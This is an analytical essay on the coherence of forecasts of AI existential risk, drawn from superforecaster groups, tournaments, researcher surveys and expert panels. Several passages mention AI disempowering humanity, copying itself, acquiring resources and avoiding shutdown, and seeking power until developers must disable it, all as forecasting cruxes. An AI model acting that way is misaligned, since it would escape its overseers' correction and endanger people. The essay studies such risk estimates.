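The 2.4% is more than twice the group's total for Carlsmith's argument and over eleven times the product of its medians. The longer period could explain much of the difference. Of the 40 percentage points for AGI by 2070, 28 fall after 2043. In most of the cases where AGI arrives by 2070, it would therefore have existed for less than three decades by Carlsmith's deadline that year, and it would have another 130 years to cause a catastrophe before 2200. A slow loss of control would count towards the 6% but might happen too late to count towards the 1%.

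The two sets of questions also describe different technologies. The group gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. *Feasible* is also a weaker condition than *exists*, since people might choose not to build something they could afford.

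Other superforecasters gave much lower estimates for more demanding definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports two such estimates from a survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| What happens by 2070 | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's systems are possible and affordable | Good Judgment group | 80% |
| AGI exists | Good Judgment group | 40% |
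| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the economy as profoundly | Tournament superforecasters | 13% |
| World output in one year is over 15% above its previous record | Tournament superforecasters | 3.8% |

Because the definitions affect the estimates so much, comparing the 6% for AGI with the 1% for Carlsmith's argument can't be a strict test of coherence. Dividing the 1% by the 80% for feasibility gives a 1.25% risk of catastrophe by 2070 if his systems are feasible, and the product of the medians gives 0.26% on the same assumption. The implied risk therefore rises from 0.26% to 1.25% to 6% as the forecasters split the path to catastrophe into fewer steps. Soares would expect this from the format alone, but the AGI question's stricter definition and later deadline would also push the 6% up. To separate these effects, Good Judgment would have needed to ask the same people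 about the same systems and date in both formats.

Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI since then. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the most common view among superforecasters, held by 38%, was that AI would most likely be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey, the most common view, held by 43%, was that it would most likely be "the technology of the century". This shift is relevant to the early premises, about which the Good Judgment group was already less sceptical than Carlsmith, but it doesn't show whether they would still put disempowerment at 5%.

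### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters, and gave no new total. He compared their 1% with the 5% in his original report, although he had raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022. That later estimate was more than ten times the superforecasters'.

His main reason was that the forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much. This reason is weaker than it sounds, as he partly concedes, because people who know the same considerations can still weigh them very differently, and good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining their weightings. If so, their numbers could be informative even where their written reviews are unconvincing.

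Carlsmith also doubted how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. That is a good reason to give these estimates less weight than their forecasts of next year's election, but it doesn't favour his own number over theirs, because he has no proven record on such questions either.

His third reason was that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. This is sound reasoning, because expected disagreement should change an estimate less than unexpected disagreement. But as Carlsmith notes, if higher numbers from the group would have raised his estimate, lower ones must reduce it at least a little. Suppose he had started at 10%, thought it 75% likely that the group would come out below him, and would have gone up to 13% if it didn't. If the group did come out below him, he should go down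 to 9%, because 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 13% = 10%.

That example treats all low answers alike, but a group answer of 1% should change his estimate more than one of 8%. How much more depends on what he expected, and he didn't record a forecast of the results. He thinks he would have considered lower numbers more likely, but no one can now check how much of the disagreement he had expected.

Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise, because whether permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question. He is right that skill at predicting events gives them no special authority on ethics. But that premise explains little of the disagreement. If the group had accepted his 95% instead of its own 40%, the product of its medians would have been 0.5%, still a tenth of his product.

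He did count the results as evidence against his own view, along with the fact that financial markets and academic economists generally don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI. A small move toward the group's view is therefore defensible, but his reasons don't show how small it should be.

It is harder for him to decide how far to move toward the group's view because the group's stages and its total disagree, and he could defer to either. Suppose he went back to his original six numbers and gave the group a fifth of the weight, averaging logarithms. His 5.1% would fall to 2.7% if he averaged the stages one by one, but to 3.7% if he averaged only the totals.

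## Tournaments between superforecasters and experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters debated with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or risks to humanity in general. The organisers divided the danger to humanity by cause instead of by stage. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises that year were a smaller group and debated only among themselves.

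Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams from their own group, moved to mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote before the tournament, recommends reciprocal scoring for such questions. Each participant also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will answer, and scores better the closer these predictions are to the actual answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, notes some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast the near future more accurately, but it is unclear whether that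 extends to distant events.

These are the final medians for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

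The 20% of participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, of whom there were only five. This is weak support for the low estimates, because superforecasters scored better than experts by being better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

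### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Both findings fit this explanation, but the first also fits a simpler one. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it outperforms people would give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

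Participants also argued less than the tournament's design suggests. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled that people had already been taking part for months when superforecasters and experts met, and that the organisers no longer required them to post. Another said they had contributed less than they intended because it took so much effort. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The first participant thought other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides. Still, a total that didn't change during the tournament may not have been seriously challenged.

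### Whether the causes add up to the total

The organisers asked for the total risk from all causes as a separate question, so it is possible to compare the total with the sum of its parts. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
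| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% | 6% |
| Total, from the separate question | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Difference | 1.07% | 0.53% | 50% |

For catastrophe, the estimates for individual causes add up to only about one percentage point less than the total estimate. The difference could cover causes that the organisers didn't ask about, such as a conventional world war. Few people would arrive at 9.05% by intuition, so some of the forecasters near the median had probably added up their own estimates.

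For extinction, the total is more than twice the sum for the listed causes. If unlisted causes explained both differences, superforecasters would have to consider them a bigger extinction risk than AI. They would also have to think that a catastrophe from an unlisted cause had a 50% chance of ending humanity, compared with 18% for an AI catastrophe and 2% for a nuclear one. It is hard to think of a cause that would fit these estimates.

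The mismatch is larger for 2050. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to about 0.04%, and the risk from pathogens by 2050 can't exceed the 0.012% that superforecasters gave for 2100. The parts therefore come to at most 0.054%, but the total was 0.3%, over five times as much.

If some forecasters counted an AI-designed pathogen under both AI and pathogens, the sum is too high, and correcting it would widen the mismatch. The direction of the mismatch is also surprising, because in the experiments behind support theory, people's estimates for the parts usually added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

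Taking medians could explain some of the gap. If three people each worry about a different cause, giving it 0.9% and the other two 0.05% each, everyone's total is 1%, but the median for each cause is 0.05%, and the three medians add up to only 0.15%. The effect disappears if the same people are the most worried about every cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, so the effect probably accounts for only part of the gap. Some forecasters may also have used "1%" loosely, as people seem to have done in the organisers' public survey, where asking for odds instead of percentages produced far lower answers. But the median of 0.3% for 2050 shows that many were willing to give smaller numbers.

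The experts' answers are harder to check. Their median totals were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12%, which leaves eight percentage points for everything else. That is plausible, since superforecasters gave the other three causes almost six points. For extinction, AI experts gave AI 3%, biological experts gave pathogens 1.01% and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. These add up to 4.6%, leaving 1.4 points of the 6%. However, the figures come from different people (only seven for pathogens), while the totals come from experts in every field, so a mismatch wouldn't make any one expert incoherent.

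Williams found a similar problem within the biological questions. Experts gave a much higher probability than superforecasters did that pathogens would kill large numbers of people. But the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups weren't connecting their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

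### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
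|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Overall, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual participants in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Expecting slow change was therefore reasonable on most questions, but it hurt accuracy on AI.

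The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, favouring the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one result alone.

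The effect on the long-run total depends on how much of that total comes from the possibility that AI arrives soon. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the risk of human extinction if AI that can cheaply replace human labour exists by 2070. The median among 78 superforecasters was 1% by 2100. Without that assumption, the same people had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Tournament superforecasters gave such AI a 13% chance of existing by 2070. Someone who held all three views would have to put the risk at about 0.11% if such AI doesn't exist by then, since 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% = 0.225%.

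If the benchmark results made her double the 13% to 26%, her total would rise to 0.34%. Raising it to 50% would make the total 0.55%, and raising it to 100% would make it 1%, a third of the experts' median. The results should raise her total, but news about the pace of progress can't take it above 1% unless she also changes her mind about what such AI would do.

She might also conclude that a forecaster who gave 2.3% to something that happened three years later shouldn't trust her own low numbers. That is reasonable for forecasts of AI capabilities, but less clearly so for forecasts of extinction, because the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament and their various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

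We can't tell whether participants made such revisions. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their published totals are therefore old, but that doesn't mean the forecasters are anchored to them.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute held a smaller, more structured debate between eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

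The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the other side's arguments. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists surveyed said that working on a study with an intellectual opponent had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists usually had new data to discuss, whereas the AI forecasters had mostly arguments.

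The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. For each candidate, they gave the probability of a yes and their estimates for 2100 after a yes and after a no. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Sceptics thought this about 1% likely, but a yes would raise their estimate for 2100 from 0.1% to 1%.

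Those numbers also determine the sceptics' estimate after a no, because the possible future estimates must average out to the present one, as they did for Carlsmith. Since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%, a no should lower their estimate only to 0.091%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the concerned group thinks a yes is 40% likely and would go from 20% to 23% after a yes and to 18% after a no. After a yes, both groups would be more worried, and the gap between them would grow from 19.9 percentage points to 22. After a no, it would shrink to 17.9. An observer who puts the chance of a yes at 20.5%, halfway between the two groups' estimates, would expect an average gap of about 18.7 points, just over one point less than now.

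The actual result was similar. A leading crux would close about 1.2 points of a typical pair's 22.7-point gap, or 5%. The institute points out that this shouldn't be very surprising, because people who expected one question to settle most of their disagreement would already disagree less.

A coherent sceptic must expect to remain a sceptic. If her estimate is 0.12%, she can give at most a 0.6% chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 20%, because a higher chance would by itself put her present estimate above 0.12%. Someone at 20% faces no such limit, and could coherently give a 50% chance to falling to 0.12%, provided that she would otherwise rise to about 40%. A coherent sceptic should expect her estimate to barely move for several years, whether or not she was right to start so low.

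The groups nearly agreed on whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in over 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's total risk estimate by its estimate for arrival gives a risk, if such AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so they disagreed almost entirely about what happens afterwards. Even if the sceptics became certain that such AI would arrive, their total would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%, so they could see rapid progress in AI and barely change their total. They would still have to consider whether earlier arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2100.

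The groups disagree more about timing than about the eventual outcome. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, population collapse and very low human wellbeing. A sceptic can therefore give a probability of 0.12% by 2100 and still be very concerned about AI. Events before 2030 provide little evidence about whether the transition will take decades or centuries.

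The groups' different dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinctions of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The institute describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on their assumption, but starting from a historical pattern is ordinary reasoning. It becomes anchoring only if evidence that AI is an exception has no effect. The sceptics said they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps, but that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect their view.

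Commenters disagreed about how to interpret this. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. Another noticed that the concerned group began the summary of its own view with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, as Soares had argued against Carlsmith. The sceptics' summary of that view left this claim out. The institute judged that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but if the commenter is right, the sceptics may have understood the concerned group less well than the institute believed.

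One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their estimates. Learning from well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group's overall estimate can stay the same even when each member has seen reasons to change it.

### Conditional trees

The institute also looked for better questions to ask. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate considerably. They could then suppose this event had happened and name a later one, producing a tree of events with a probability at each branch. McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight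 superforecasters how likely each event was and how they would update if it did or did not happen.

They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A simplified version averages the size of the change over both answers, weighted by probability. For the sceptics, a yes from METR has a 1% probability and would raise their estimate by 0.9 percentage points, while a no has a 99% probability and would lower it by 0.009 points. The average change is about 0.02 points. For the concerned group with the invented numbers, it would be 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 2 = 2.4 points. A question about an event that would greatly change a forecaster's estimate therefore has little value if she is almost sure the event won't happen.

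To make the values easier to interpret, McCaslin and colleagues expressed them as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. They then compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

| Question | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
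| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or other basic rights | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power | 1.59% |
| Best popular question (success of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety project) | 0.28% |
| Second-best popular question (a long-running bet on the Turing test) | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 new questions had a higher value than every popular question. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among those with answers between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and forecasters that this could have been chance. The eight superforecasters also estimated very small probabilities quickly, which is hard to do consistently.

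The popular questions have low values, so a superforecaster who leaves her extinction estimate unchanged after an AI passes the Turing test is acting roughly as her earlier answers implied. Leaving it unchanged after a dramatic change in deep learning revenue would be harder to reconcile with those answers. But the top-ranked question is about AI already killing people on a large scale, so some of the evidence that would change her estimate most would arrive only after a disaster had begun.

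## Panels, surveys and automated forecasters questioned repeatedly

Detecting a total that stays the same while its parts change requires asking the same questions at least twice. The best-known candidate is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, of 2,778 researchers, and the paper's 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares it with the earlier ones.

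| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which they have a 50% chance of being able to do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
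| Mean probability of an extremely bad one | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers giving an extremely bad one at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Over the same period, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

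### What the researchers' 5% measures

The question told the researchers to assume that such machines will exist at some point, so their 5% corresponds to the forecaster's estimate for escape and deaths together, not to her total. The result therefore only resembles her second year, when her arrival estimate rose and her total didn't. She could become certain that powerful AI will arrive next year and coherently keep the same estimate for escape and deaths, unless she thinks haste makes AI more dangerous.

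AI Impacts also asked about extinction without that assumption, in three versions that went to different people chosen at random:

| Cause of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
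| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The version in the top row has no deadline, so someone who was already sure that machines would eventually do every task has no reason to raise her answer just because she now expects it in 2047 instead of 2060. Only 149 people answered that version in 2022, so the mean could have changed by up to about four points undetected.

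Answers to the version with a deadline should rise when such machines are expected sooner, but not by much. Suppose the risk is proportional to the number of years people spend alongside them. The 2022 forecast leaves 62 of the next hundred years after their arrival, and the 2023 forecast leaves 76. A risk of 5% would then rise to 6.1%, and someone who thinks in round numbers would still answer 5%.

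Round answers also make a median hard to shift. In 2022, 48% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If another 3% had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. By 2023, the share giving at least 10% had fallen to 38% and the mean had fallen by more than a third, but the median didn't move because 58% still gave at least 5%. As a group, the researchers had become less pessimistic about the consequences of powerful AI but expected it sooner.

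Those two changes partly offset each other. In the 2022 forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2060, and multiplying this by the mean of 14% gives 7%. With a mean of 9%, that chance would have to be 78% for the product to stay at 7%. There is no sign in the survey that anyone did this calculation, so if the changes did cancel out, the researchers didn't intend them to.

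Medians for other questions barely moved either, so whatever keeps the medians stable isn't specific to questions about catastrophe. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

### Whether the researchers were anchored

AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so the unchanged median can't be evidence of individuals sticking to their earlier answers. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. The change seems to have made little difference, since in 2023 authors from the original two venues and those from the new ones differed by only about three months in their forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task.

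Researchers could still have anchored on a published number. The invitations linked to earlier surveys, which had drawn much public attention, so some people may have seen the 5% before answering. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that is evidence against anchoring. In it, other researchers put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences and got a median of 2%, even though the 2016 results had been in print for a year by then.

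The researchers may also have used 5% loosely, as the public seems to use small percentages. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, whether they had thought about the subject a lot or a little. It was also 5% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, although they expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the others. But when asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment, that group gave a median of 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, so wording affects the answers even of people who favor round numbers.

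The extinction questions also have a coherence problem. The first version covers any extinction caused by AI advances, which includes the second version's narrower case, where people fail to control AI. Yet in both years researchers gave the narrower case a higher probability. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted herself. Naming a specific way AI could cause extinction apparently made extinction seem more likely, as support theory would predict.

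The forecast arrival dates are also unreliable. The 2023 forecasts for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job are about 70 years apart, although the two are nearly the same thing. For machines that can do every task, people who were given a probability and named a year expected a 50% chance within 17 years, while people who were given a year and named a probability expected it within 34. Both gaps are larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is probably still real, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings both times, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

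A newer survey round might settle some of this. AlexChalk (2025) posted a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. As of January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a new guide to the survey's methods but no results from that round.

Surveys of other groups can't fill the gap, because the answer depends heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the undated extinction question, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another unusual group, in which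 half expected machines to do every task by 2030 and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Because the samples differ, the gap between these figures and the researchers' 5% is not evidence that opinions changed over time.

Individuals would provide a better test of coherence than panels, since the sample can't change, but few have published both their component probabilities and their overall estimate at two dates. Carlsmith revised only his overall estimate, Hubinger gave no component probabilities, and Shah revised one component and his overall estimate within a single review. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises left the fullest record, but the group's membership changed between rounds.

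### The same panel, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

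Individual forecasts changed in both directions, which these averages don't show. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Experts' average probability for levels 9 and 10 together rose from 32% to 35%, a real change of opinion but a small one for nine months of rapid progress in AI.

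The panel's catastrophe estimates come from one survey, in May and June 2026, so they can't show whether the same experts' estimates of catastrophe also rose. They can show whether the parts agree with the total, and how far the total should move in future. The first three rows below give the median expert's probability that AI causes a global catastrophe. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel published the two conditional estimates, and the overall figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

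| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If it is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Implied probability of rapid progress | 24% | 25% | 38% |

The bottom row treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. The overall risk is then a weighted average of the two conditional risks, and solving for the weight gives

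probability of rapid progress = (overall − slow) ÷ (rapid − slow)

For 2050, the weight is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 25%. A coherent person has only one probability that progress up to 2030 will be rapid, so all three columns should give the same answer. Rounding can easily explain the difference between 24% and 25%, but not quite the 38%. If the 0.3% was rounded from a figure between 0.25% and 0.35%, the weight for 2030 is between 18% and 29%. If the 5% was rounded from a figure between 4.5% and 5.5%, the weight for 2100 is between 31% and 44%.

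### The missing middle scenario

The panel has also considered moderate progress. In 2025, the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

In November 2025, readers pointed out that the question behind those numbers had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance. Another expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happened and 5% to choose it if it didn't. She would answer 22%, close to her real probability. The institute accepted the correction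 and now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

If the shares nevertheless roughly match the probabilities, the panel's answers imply a 1.2% risk by 2050 under moderate progress. The slow scenario contributes 0.28 × 1% and the rapid one 0.23 × 5%, a total of 1.43 percentage points. The moderate scenario must contribute the other 0.57 points, and 0.57 ÷ 0.49 = 1.2%. The same calculation gives 0.1% by 2030 and 4.4% by 2100.

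All three figures lie between the slow and rapid ones, so the panel's answers can be coherent. The pattern is also plausible. If progress is moderate until 2030, the most capable systems arrive later, so the danger stays close to that of the slow scenario for a couple of decades and then rises further above it. A two-scenario average can't represent this, so the weight on rapid progress has to rise to 38% to compensate.

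The calculation mixes average shares from 2025 with median risks from 2026, and medians needn't combine as one person's answers would. Even so, if moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the panel can't coherently put the probability of rapid progress above about 24%. If that probability were 40%, the overall risk would have to be at least 0.45% by 2030 and 2.6% by 2050, compared with the published 0.3% and 2%. The panel's eighth survey asked when rapid progress would arrive. A probability well above 24% for 2030 would suggest that the panel hadn't raised its overall risk estimates to match its estimates of the components.

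The table also shows how little the total risk estimates should change in response to ordinary news. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should add 0.09 points to the risk by 2030, 0.4 points by 2050 and 0.8 points by 2100. An expert who answers in whole percentages would need to move 25 points before raising her 2050 estimate from 2% to 3%. If the three-point rise in her colleagues' expectations of AI's impact had gone entirely from slow to rapid progress, it would have justified an increase of about 0.1 points in the 2050 estimate. Panellists who repeat 2% next year may therefore be consistent with their own conditional forecasts.

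The panel's estimates are also consistent when the risk is divided by cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, five points more than the chance of one from AI. Overall, the figures are 10% and 5%, the same gap. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of about 6.7%, with about 4.7 points from other causes. The panel seems to put the risk from other causes at about five points regardless of how fast AI progresses, which fits poorly with some panellists' view that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

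### Twenty-four risks on one list

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland divided the dangers of AI much more finely. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others reasoned, and answer again. University of Queensland (2026) reports three rounds of answers, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* dates them to late 2025. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, but people can still drift towards an answer just because the group favours it. Agreement in the third round may therefore reflect good arguments, anchoring or both.

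In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. These probabilities add up to at least 180%, so the risks can't be mutually exclusive, and more than one would have to turn catastrophic in some possible futures.

The chance that at least one of the 18 risks reaches the threshold depends on how much they overlap. If each has at least a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that all 18 stay below the threshold is at most 0.90¹⁸ = 15%, so the total risk is at least 85%. If they overlap completely, so that one disaster counts under every heading, the total is only as high as the largest single risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance for weapons and mass harm,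 so the study is compatible with a total anywhere from about 20% to near certainty.

The risks must overlap considerably. The list includes competition between developers, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons, and a single attack with a weapon that a company had rushed to release could fall under all three. Safety measures don't narrow the range much. Even in a future with sensible, affordable precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic, and five of them more than 10%. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would become catastrophic would then be at least 78%.

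These totals are hard to reconcile with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 62% for a major harm event by 2050. If such an event happens, the panel gives it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035, which implies overall probabilities of about 16% and 31%. Yet the panel's event has a lower death threshold, fifty instead of a million. Any event that kills a million people also kills fifty, so someone who sees a 20% chance of mass harm killing a million people by 2030 can't coherently give the panel's event 16% by 2031.

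Part of the gap comes from what counts as a catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a collapse of democratic norms could count even if it killed no one and destroyed no property. The study's question also covers harm from a kind of risk, which can build up over many incidents, while the panel's covers a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, or about $100 billion over five years at that rate. Only some of that crime involves AI, but fraud losses could pass the study's $100 billion threshold without any incident that the panel would count.

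The method probably matters as well. The Delphi figures are means and the panel's are medians, and in AI Impacts' survey of researchers the mean for extinction was three times the median. The Delphi experts also spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might put 20% on each level, including catastrophic, for every risk. Experts filling in 24 such scales may have spread their answers out, as the students did with the fault tree. The format could have raised all of the 10% figures, but it doesn't fully explain them, because the experts gave different risks different answers.

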